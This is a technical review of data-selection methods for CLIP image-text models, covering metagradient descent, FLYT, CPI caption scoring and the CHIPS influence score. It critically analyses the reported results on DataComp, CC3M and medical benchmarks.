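An exact derivative can still be useless for choosing data. Engstrom and colleagues often obtained infinite metagradients with standard training routines. Even a finite metagradient helps little if it changes sharply when the data changes, because a derivative describes an infinitesimal change, and adding or removing a pair is a much larger one.

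They therefore measure how smoothly a training routine responds to changes in its data, a property they call *metasmoothness*. They train three models: one on the original data, one with a small change to the data and one with twice that change. For each parameter, they check whether the second half of the change moved it in the same direction as the first. The parameter counts as +1 if it did and −1 if it didn't, weighted by its net movement. Suppose one parameter goes from 0.10 to 0.12 to 0.14 and another from 0.10 to 0.13 to 0.11. The first moves in the same direction both times, for a net movement of 0.04, while the second reverses and ends 0.01 from where it started. The metasmoothness is then (0.04 − 0.01)/0.05 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1.

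For a small image classifier, a wider network, a smaller final output and an earlier normalisation step made training smoother with little loss of accuracy. DataComp does not allow such changes to the model, so for CLIP, Engstrom and colleagues instead added a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁷, inside a square root in Adam. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Without the constant, the slope of that square root would grow without limit as the average approaches zero, and the constant keeps it finite.

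### From metagradients to a training set

Metagradient descent adjusts how many times each pair appears in the training set. It starts from a random selection, trains a CLIP model and computes the metagradient. It then adds a copy of each pair that would lower the target loss and removes a copy of each pair that would raise it. The next round trains a new model on the revised set.

Counts are whole numbers, so training can't be differentiated with respect to them. Engstrom and colleagues instead give the pairs adjustable weights at a single step, step 2,800 of 3,125. The metagradient then estimates the effect of adding a small amount of a pair to that step's batch. Pairs outside the current training set also get scores, so a pair removed in an earlier round can return. Because the weights act only at step 2,800, the derivative has to be computed through only about the last tenth of the run.

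The calculation accounts for both of a pair's roles in the contrastive loss. Let $w_i$ be 1 for pairs in the batch and 0 for all others, plus the adjustable weight $z_i$. The image-to-text half of the loss is then

$$-\sum_i w_i\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{e^{S_{ii}}+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,e^{S_{ij}}},$$

where S again stands for similarities divided by the temperature. (The paper omits the minus sign.) For a pair n outside the batch, the derivative with respect to $z_n$ at zero is the pair's own loss against the batch plus the sum of $e^{S_{kn}}/\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}$ over the images k in the batch. That is the same combination of a positive and a negative part that ECIF uses, with the fraction the right way up.

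Each round updates one eighth of the pool. At first, the update uses only the sign of each metagradient. Because the number of copies of a pair cannot fall below zero, this rule adds more copies than it removes, and the training set grows. To prevent this, after some rounds the researchers fix the size of each eighth and change only the pairs with the most extreme metagradients. Copies also cause a problem in CLIP training, because two copies of a pair in the same batch are negatives for each other. To make this rarer, every batch draws equally from all eight parts.

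### The result at the small scale

Engstrom and colleagues report these average scores over the 38 tasks:

| Training set | Score | Gain over the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.13 | – |
| Best original DataComp filter | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| EcoDatum, the previous leader | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Metagradient descent | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The paper describes the improvement as twice that of the previous leader. This is slightly overstated, since the rounded figures give a factor of 1.8, but the lead is large. Raising an average over 38 tasks by 0.04 would take, for example, a gain of 10 percentage points on each of 15 tasks. Noise in a few tasks is unlikely to explain that, although the table doesn't report variation across training seeds. Metagradient descent also had a smaller pool to choose from, because about 20% of the original web links no longer led to the same data.

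The method overtook all earlier results within a few rounds, and its score kept rising for roughly 40 rounds. At about four GPU-hours per training run, 40 rounds take 160 GPU-hours, not counting the time to compute metagradients. Each step up in scale multiplies this by at least ten, and Engstrom and colleagues tested only the smallest scale.

It is uncertain how well the result would carry over to larger scales. Gadre and colleagues found that filters usually rank similarly at different scales, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But the filter that did best at the two largest scales, which keeps pairs with both a high CLIP similarity and an image resembling ImageNet's, scored only 0.144 at the small scale, while filtering by CLIP similarity alone scored 0.173. A model that sees only 12.8 million samples may benefit from different pairs than one that sees a thousand times as many.

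### Filter Like You Test

*Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) trains a scoring model to predict which pairs are useful. The method, FLYT, also uses a reference model, an ordinary CLIP model. At each step, the scoring model assigns weights to a batch of 4,096 pairs from the pool, and the reference model takes one training step on the weighted batch. FLYT then computes the updated reference model's loss on labelled ImageNet training photographs. It backpropagates this loss through the update and the pair weights to the scoring model, which learns to give more weight to pairs that lower the loss.

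FLYT thus looks one step ahead, while metagradient descent follows a change through the last 325 steps or so. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the derivative of the target loss with respect to a pair's weight $w_i$ would be

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_+)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\frac{\partial L_{\text{batch}}}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\theta_+$ are the updated weights. This is close to the dot product that TracIn adds up over checkpoints, except that here the loss also includes the pair's role as a negative. (FLYT uses a variant of Adam, which makes the formula more complicated.)

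The scores are also less specific to each pair than TracIn's. FLYT trains on 20.5 million draws from a pool of 119 million pairs, so at least 83% of the pairs never contribute a gradient. The scoring model rates these by generalising from the pairs it trained on, using image and caption embeddings from one of OpenAI's CLIP models. Those embeddings are essential, since with a randomly initialised encoder in their place, training on the selected data gave an ImageNet accuracy of 15.7%, less than training on the whole pool.

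Shechter and Carmon reach the record accuracy of 40.1% by adding two methods to FLYT, which does not reach it alone. Mixing-FLYT (M-FLYT) uses the same kind of training to learn how to combine 12 scores, including CLIP similarities, several published filters and FLYT's own score. Soft cap sampling then decides how often each pair appears. It draws pairs with probabilities set by their scores, and after each draw it subtracts a penalty from the drawn pair's score. With a penalty of 0.15, ten draws reduce a pair's relative probability to e⁻¹·⁵, or 22%, of its original value.

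The table gives medium-scale results in per cent. The first two rows come from Gadre and colleagues, who had the full pool of 128 million pairs. VTAB is a collection of varied image tasks.

| Training set | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | VTAB | Retrieval | All 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 17.6 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 27.3 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 32.8 |
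| FLYT | 31.6 | 25.1 | 33.1 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| M-FLYT | 35.9 | 29.4 | 38.3 | 31.0 | 37.1 |
| M-FLYT, soft cap (0.15) | 40.1 | 31.1 | 39.1 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| M-FLYT, soft cap (0.25) | 39.5 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 31.0 | 37.8 |

Gradients account for only part of the improvement to 40.1% ImageNet accuracy. The best single score among the 12, from a CLIP model trained as a data filter, gave 34.2%. Putting all 12 scores on the same scale and adding them with equal weight gave 34.4%. Learning the weights from gradients instead raised this to 35.9%, and soft cap sampling added the remaining 4.2 points. FLYT's own score contributed something the others lacked, since leaving it out of the mixture lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

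### Leaderboard comparisons and dead links

At the small scale, the 0.22 from metagradient descent is well above the average of 0.185 that Shechter and Carmon report for M-FLYT. Their table does not include metagradient descent, and the best leaderboard entry it lists is EcoDatum, at 0.182. At the medium scale, their ImageNet accuracy was about two points above the highest earlier result, but their average, given as 37.7% in the conference abstract of *Filter Like You Test*, was below the 38.8% reached by the best earlier dataset. That dataset combined three filters, one of which relied on private data.

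Differences of a point or less between papers mean little, because the pool is no longer the same for everyone. DataComp distributes web addresses instead of images, and many have stopped working. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) could obtain only 14.7 million of the 19.2 million pairs in a published subset. Shechter and Carmon retrained CLIP on the available part of several published subsets. The average for the best earlier dataset fell from 38.8% to 37.8%, equal to the average for their own best selection. Retraining CLIP on the surviving pairs from earlier selections gives a fairer comparison than copying figures from the leaderboard.

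### Target data and held-out tasks

Both methods use gradients from data that resembles some of the tests, which DataComp's rules allow. Metagradient descent uses far more of it.

| Method | Data that guided the selection | Tasks whose own training data played no part |
|---|---|---|
| Metagradient descent | Training sets of 27 tasks, about 2.8 million images | 11 |
| FLYT | ImageNet training set | 37 |
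| M-FLYT | ImageNet training set, plus MS COCO and Flickr30k through one of the 12 scores | 35 |

Engstrom and colleagues kept the target images separate from the test images and set aside validation sets for tuning, so metagradient descent could not succeed by memorising test answers. But it could still favour pairs that help specifically with the 27 target tasks. Of the other 11 tasks, six are variants of ImageNet, which was a target. Only five do not closely resemble any target: scene recognition, estimating distances in street pictures, and the three retrieval and association tasks.

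The published average does not show whether these five tasks improved. If the other 11 tasks stayed the same, the 27 target tasks would have improved by 12.7 percentage points on average to produce the gain of 0.09. Separate averages for the two groups would settle the question without more training.

FLYT provides better evidence on this point because ImageNet was its only target. It scored 27.6% on retrieval, compared with 21.9% for the whole pool and 25.1% for the CLIP similarity filter, so the gain extends to a quite different kind of task. On VTAB, FLYT did far better than the whole pool but slightly worse than the similarity filter. Its advantage over that filter is largest on ImageNet.

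M-FLYT's retrieval score of 31.0% is harder to interpret. One of its 12 input scores comes from a model that Shechter and Carmon fine-tuned on the training sets of MS COCO and Flickr30k, two of the datasets used to test retrieval. Leaving out that input score and a related one lowered retrieval to 28.1%. Tuning for ImageNet can also harm retrieval. Soft cap sampling with the lighter penalty gives the highest ImageNet accuracy, but it scores 1.8 points lower on retrieval than M-FLYT without the sampling.

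Training FLYT on 22 tasks instead of ImageNet alone left the average at 33.0%. ImageNet made up most of the combined data, but giving all 22 tasks equal weight lowered the average to 31.1%, perhaps because the smallest training sets then repeated too often.

### What a better dataset says about the scores

A selection test can succeed even if many individual scores are wrong, because errors cancel out when a method changes a million counts at once. A rough calculation for one round of metagradient descent shows this.

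An eighth of the available pool is about 1.28 million pairs. Suppose that an extra copy of each pair would change the target loss by the same small amount, with half of the pairs lowering it and half raising it, and that the effects add up. If the metagradient has the right sign for only 52% of the pairs, the correct changes outnumber the wrong ones by about 51,000. Random guessing would typically produce a surplus of about 1,100 in either direction. The round would almost certainly improve the training set, even though the sign of each score is barely more accurate than chance. On the same assumptions, the linear datamodeling score would be only about 0.04, even without seed noise.

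The repeated rounds make the final result even less informative about any one set of scores. Metagradient descent rescores the pairs after every change, so it can correct earlier mistakes, whereas a removal test compares one prediction with one outcome. The scores also estimate the effect of extra training on a pair late in the run, while removing a pair takes it out of the whole run. MAGIC's success with random removals for other models does not establish how well metagradients predict removals for CLIP.

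The rule for using the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. With the same M-FLYT scores, CLIP reached 35.9% accuracy on ImageNet when Shechter and Carmon kept the top 20% of pairs, and 40.1% when they used soft cap sampling. The difference comes only from how many copies of each pair were in the training set. Soft cap sampling included some pairs as many as 56 times.

A method may succeed by measuring a pair's effect or by finding pairs that look like the target data. Shechter and Carmon trained a simple classifier to distinguish ImageNet photographs from pictures in the pool, then selected the pairs that looked most like ImageNet. This gave an ImageNet accuracy of 26.8% and an average of 29.4%, against 31.6% and 32.3% for FLYT with the same target data and type of embeddings. The gradients therefore seem to add something beyond resemblance. The classifier ignored the captions,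 which may explain part of the gap, but a second classifier that used captions and a different reference set also did worse than FLYT.

Engstrom and colleagues don't report comparing metagradient descent with a filter that selects pairs resembling the same 27 training sets. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from the target data. Without it, the difference in results between metagradient descent and EcoDatum could come from their targets as well as their scoring.

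Metagradient descent could also provide a direct test of its predictions with almost no extra computation. It trains a new model after every round, so the target loss before and after each change is already available. The metagradients predict that change only up to a constant factor, because they describe one training step instead of the whole run. Comparing predicted and measured changes over 40 rounds would show whether rounds with larger predicted gains bring larger measured gains. All these changes follow the metagradient, so a fuller test would add some rounds that change counts at random. Predicting the results of those rounds requires accurate scores for ordinary pairs as well as for those the method chose to add or remove.

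## Training on the best-scored part of CC3M and of domain-specific data

A training subset can improve CLIP on one task and weaken it on another. On DataComp, Shechter and Carmon's soft cap sampling raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered retrieval performance. Two other tests of data selection measured both for several subsets of equal size. One keeps the half of CC3M made up of image-caption pairs whose similarity depends strongly on the nouns in the caption. The other uses an influence score called CHIPS to choose medical pairs for further training of an already trained CLIP model.

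### Scoring captions by replacing their nouns

A caption can match its picture well because of a single word. Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, propose Counterfactual Phrase Intervention (CPI) to find captions in which more of the content matters. CPI replaces the main noun of a phrase with a made-up word and measures how far the image-caption similarity s falls:

$$\Delta_j=s(I,T)-s(I,\tilde T_j),$$

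where $\tilde T_j$ is caption T with the noun in phrase j replaced. One of OpenAI's CLIP models supplies the similarities, and its weights stay fixed. The made-up word has as many text tokens as the original and the same capitals and endings, so the drop should reflect lost meaning rather than a change in length or grammar. A pair's score is the average drop over its phrases.

Suppose the caption "a dog chasing a ball along the beach" has a similarity of 0.31 with its photograph. Replacing "dog" lowers this to 0.25, "ball" to 0.30 and "beach" to 0.29. These drops of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02 average 0.03. A caption with three drops of 0.03 would get the same score, although Go and colleagues argue that averaging favours captions in which several phrases matter over those dominated by one cue.

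They also checked whether the similarity drops only because the made-up words are strange. Over 100,000 substitutions, made-up words lowered the similarity by 0.023 on average, real words from the same category by 0.018, and real words from other categories by 0.026. Strangeness alone would not explain this, because familiar words from other categories lowered the similarity more than made-up words did. A word from the same category probably has a smaller effect because it keeps part of the original meaning.

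Go and colleagues call CPI a sensitivity signal and say that it does not identify causes. It is not an attribution score in the sense used so far, because it does not estimate what would change if a pair were missing from training. Training on the chosen pairs therefore tests whether they make a good training set, and this test has all the limits of selection tests described for DataComp.

### Half of CC3M

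Go and colleagues first kept the 70% of the 2.22 million CC3M pairs that had the highest image-caption similarity, to remove obvious mismatches. They then ranked these 1.56 million pairs by CPI and kept the top 1.11 million, half of the original set.

They trained a ViT-B/32 model on this half, on a random half, on the half with the highest similarity and on the full data. All runs started from the same checkpoint. It had probably been trained little, since the models reach only about 7% on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% for the same architecture trained on LAION-400M. The table gives averages and standard deviations over two seeds, in per cent. SugarCrepe and VL-CheckList test whether a model prefers a correct caption to a slightly altered one. The last column covers altered relations between objects.

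| Training data | ImageNet | Flickr recall at 1 | Flickr recall at 5 | SugarCrepe | VL-CheckList relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.27 ± 0.07 | 12.16 ± 0.11 | 30.20 ± 0.01 | 57.78 ± 0.09 | 37.71 ± 0.43 |
| Random half | 7.06 ± 0.00 | 11.86 ± 0.28 | 29.06 ± 0.25 | 57.56 ± 0.33 | 39.15 ± 0.50 |
| Most similar half | 7.30 ± 0.00 | 11.72 ± 0.70 | 30.75 ± 0.38 | 57.99 ± 0.43 | 38.62 ± 0.02 |
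| CPI half | 7.43 ± 0.01 | 12.30 ± 0.00 | 30.94 ± 0.32 | 58.49 ± 0.45 | 39.62 ± 0.12 |

The three halves are the same size, and because Go and colleagues kept the optimisation settings fixed, the models trained on them should also have seen the same number of samples. The CPI half scores best in every column. Its leads over the random half on ImageNet (0.37 points) and recall at 5 (1.88) are large compared with the spread between seeds. Its lead of 0.44 in recall at 1 is close to the standard error for such a difference, which is about 0.4 when the four standard deviations are pooled.

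CPI accounts for little of the paper's headline result, a gain of 1.91 points on relations over the full data. Training on the random half gained 1.44 points, and CPI's remaining lead of 0.47 is about one standard deviation. In the usual form of this benchmark, the model chooses between two captions, so guessing would give 50%. All four models score well below that, and training on less varied data may only have made the models less consistently wrong.

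The same caution applies to the gains that Go and colleagues report for NegCLIP, a variant of CLIP training that adds altered captions as hard negatives. Its relation score rose from 37.72% with the full data to 41.56% with the CPI half, but they report no score for a random half.

It is also unclear how much the second stage adds to the first. In an exploratory sweep with one seed, keeping the most similar 70% of pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.15 points over the full data, average recall at 1 by 0.45 and SugarCrepe by 0.65. Training on the CPI half raised them by 0.16, 0.14 and 0.71. However, ImageNet accuracy with the full data is 7.41% in the sweep and 7.27% in the main table, a difference almost as large as these ImageNet gains.

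The experiment lacks a control trained on a random 1.11 million of the 1.56 million pairs that pass the first stage. The most similar half is a less direct comparison for the CPI half, because it also changes how strictly the pairs are filtered by similarity. The two halves must share at least 60% of their pairs, since both come from the same pool. They probably share a little over 70%, because CPI scores and similarity are almost uncorrelated within that pool (correlation 0.08).

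### The parts of the CHIPS score

CLIP models trained on web data do poorly on many medical images. One remedy is to continue training them on medical image-caption pairs. *CHIPS* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) uses an influence score to choose those pairs from BIOMEDICA, a pool of 24 million from the scientific literature. The main model it starts from is a released MetaCLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, trained on 400 million general pairs.

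The score is a product of three factors:

$$\text{score}(z)=\left(g_z^\top M^{-1}u\right)\,w_L(z)\,w_R(z).$$

The first factor estimates how much a training step on pair z would lower the loss on the target data. Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the pair's own contrastive loss, M approximates the curvature, and u is the average gradient over the target data. The target data is 200 validation examples from each of the 17 medical tasks.

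To save computation, the method uses gradients only for the temperature and the last layer of each encoder, which maps the encoder's output into the shared space. On 100,000 pairs, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from full gradients. The shortcut therefore preserves much of the ranking, but this correlation does not show that either ranking predicts the effect of retraining.

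The second factor favours pairs that the model does not yet match well:

$$w_L=(1-p)\,\big(1+\sigma(-m)\big).$$

Here p is the average probability of the correct match, m is the margin over the hardest negative in the batch, and σ is the logistic function. A pair with p = 0.2 and m = −1 gets a weight of 1.4, while one with p = 0.95 and m = 3 gets 0.05. Pairs with wrong captions could also get high weights. The third factor, $w_R$, is higher for pairs that more closely resemble the average target image and text, but it ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73.

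Negatives also enter through the curvature matrix,

$$M=(1-\alpha)\,\frac1N\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}g_ig_j^\top+\lambda I.$$

The first sum is the kind of matrix that TRAK inverts. Zhuang and colleagues add the second to capture how negatives link the pairs in a batch. But for large N, the average of $g_ig_j^\top$ over all combinations of different pairs is almost exactly $\bar g\,\bar g^\top$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient, so the term contains no information about which pairs are hard negatives for each other.

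It subtracts from every pair's alignment with the target a fixed multiple of that pair's alignment with the average pair. If the average pair already helps the target tasks, this lowers the scores of pairs that merely resemble it. This correction may be useful, but CHIPS still leaves out a pair's role as a negative in other pairs' losses, because $g_z$ covers only the pair's own loss. ECIF and metagradient descent estimate that role.

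### Medical accuracy with 10% to 30% of the pairs

Zhuang and colleagues kept 10%, 20% or 30% of the pool and trained for five epochs on each subset. They compared CHIPS with random selection, two filters based on the subject of the image, CLIP similarity, and three influence-based scores. These scores are "Dot", which is the plain dot product of $g_z$ and u, TracIn, and a version of TRAK that uses the same last-layer gradients but only one model. TRAK usually averages over many models, so a weak result here does not contradict its success on MS COCO.

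The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the 17 medical tasks, in per cent. The model scored 23.51% before the extra training and 31.51% after training on the whole pool.

| Selected by | 10% kept | 20% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.78 | 25.00 | 26.28 |
| CLIP similarity | 24.16 | 20.01 | 19.01 |
| Dot | 25.32 | 26.39 | 23.97 |
| TracIn | 26.46 | 26.63 | 25.68 |
| TRAK | 25.19 | 24.54 | 23.54 |
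| CHIPS | 27.03 | 28.20 | 29.96 |

CHIPS has the highest average at every size. With 30% of the pairs, it reaches 95% of the accuracy from the whole pool, which the abstract describes as matching the whole pool. Its gain over the starting model is 81% of the whole pool's gain. That figure may be too high, because averaging the paper's 17 task results gives 23.8% for the starting model, 30.2% for CHIPS and 35.1% for the whole pool, which reduces CHIPS's share of the gain to 57%.

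The supplement to *CHIPS* describes fixed random seeds, but neither it nor the main paper reports repeated runs. Like TRAK, CHIPS compresses gradients with a random projection, and a comparison of three projection types gives some idea of the noise. At the largest size tested, they gave medical averages of 24.61%, 27.64% and 28.31% with 10% of the data. All three should preserve nearly the same dot products, so the 3.7-point spread makes CHIPS's 0.57-point lead over TracIn at that size hard to interpret.

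Two tasks on amyloid deposits in brain tissue add to the instability. On one, the model scored 19.85% after random selection and 88.06% after CHIPS. On the other, it scored 68.07% after random selection and 12.38% after CHIPS. Many of the models score close to 12% or 88%, which suggests that they give the same answer for nearly every picture. A 68-point change on one task moves the 17-task average by 4 points.

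CHIPS still has the highest average when both tasks are left out. At 10%, it averages 24.3%, compared with 23.7% for TracIn and 22.5% for random selection. At 30%, the averages are 28.1%, 24.4% and 24.0%, so the evidence for CHIPS is considerably stronger at the larger size.

A test on seven MetaCLIP models partly replicates this result. All seven were trained on the same 10% of the data, which CHIPS had selected using one of them. CHIPS beat random selection on all seven, but by a median of only 0.6 points. The largest lead was 2.25 points, on the main model.

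At each fraction, all methods train for the same number of steps, but training is longer at larger fractions. Five epochs take about 370 steps on 10% of the pool and 1,835 on half of it. CHIPS with 10% also beat a random half, 27.03% to 26.26%, but the two runs differ in length of training as well as in data.

The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from influence. At the 30% size, the first factor alone gave 27.84%, adding $w_L$ gave 28.50%, and adding $w_R$ to complete the method gave 29.96%. The larger increase came from $w_R$, which measures only resemblance to the target data. A natural control would be to select pairs by $w_R$ alone, since random choice and CLIP similarity do not use the 3,400 target examples.

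Training on 10% of the pool takes about a sixth of the computation of training on everything, because the whole pool must first be embedded for scoring. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes per pair, so five epochs on 10% of the pool equal about 36 million forward passes, compared with 360 million for the whole pool. Embedding the pool adds another 24 million, which the paper leaves out of its estimate of the computation needed for scoring.

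### Zero-shot accuracy and retrieval side by side

Zhuang and colleagues also tested the adapted models on 31 general classification tasks and on retrieval with Flickr8k, Flickr30k and MS COCO. The next table gives differences from training on a random subset of the same size, in percentage points. For CC3M, general zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on ImageNet. Retrieval is recall at 1, averaged over both directions.

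| Training subset | Medical zero-shot | General zero-shot | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, most similar half | – | +0.24 | −0.14 |
| CC3M, CPI half | – | +0.37 | +0.44 |
| BIOMEDICA 10%, CLIP similarity | −0.62 | +1.18 | +1.99 |
| BIOMEDICA 10%, Dot | +0.54 | −3.94 | −2.81 |
| BIOMEDICA 10%, TracIn | +1.68 | −4.95 | −2.92 |
| BIOMEDICA 10%, TRAK | +0.41 | −3.97 | −2.11 |
| BIOMEDICA 10%, CHIPS | +2.25 | −4.33 | −3.57 |
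| BIOMEDICA 30%, CHIPS | +3.68 | −4.64 | −3.74 |

Compared with random selection, all the influence-based selections improve medical accuracy but reduce general classification and retrieval scores. For CHIPS, the general losses are larger than the medical gain. The pattern holds across the seven MetaCLIP models, where CHIPS scored 1.2 to 4.6 points below random selection on general classification and 0.7 to 5.2 points below on retrieval.

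These figures contradict the abstract's claim that CHIPS causes the smallest drop on general tasks. At 10%, random selection, CLIP similarity, Dot and TRAK all retained more general classification accuracy, and only TracIn retained less. (The paper gives two ImageNet accuracies for the same CHIPS model, 61.07% and 66.88%. The reported general average fits the higher one, and both are below the 69.18% for random selection.)

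General classification and retrieval scores mostly move in the same direction in this table, but they rank the methods differently. At 10%, CHIPS is 0.62 points ahead of TracIn on classification and 0.65 behind it on retrieval. On CC3M, the comparison between the most similar half and the random half even depends on the choice of K, since the most similar half is slightly worse in recall at 1 but 1.69 points better in recall at 5.

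Compared with the model before medical training, general classification sometimes fell while retrieval improved. Training on a random 30% of BIOMEDICA lowered classification by 2.17 points and raised retrieval by 0.62. A 10% subset with fewer charts and tables lowered classification by 1.20 points and raised retrieval by 0.91. Captions from scientific articles may give the model practice with full sentences, which it needs for retrieval but not for matching images to class names. However, retrieval gains of less than a point are weak evidence without repeated runs.

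The CHIPS score is based on the loss on medical target examples, so its success on medical tasks gives no reason to expect good retrieval of everyday photographs. Targeting that kind of retrieval would require computing u from captioned photographs, selecting data again and running a new test. Whether CHIPS helps with retrieval of *medical* images is also unknown, because all three retrieval sets contain general photographs. Pairs held out from BIOMEDICA could be used to test the already trained models on medical retrieval.
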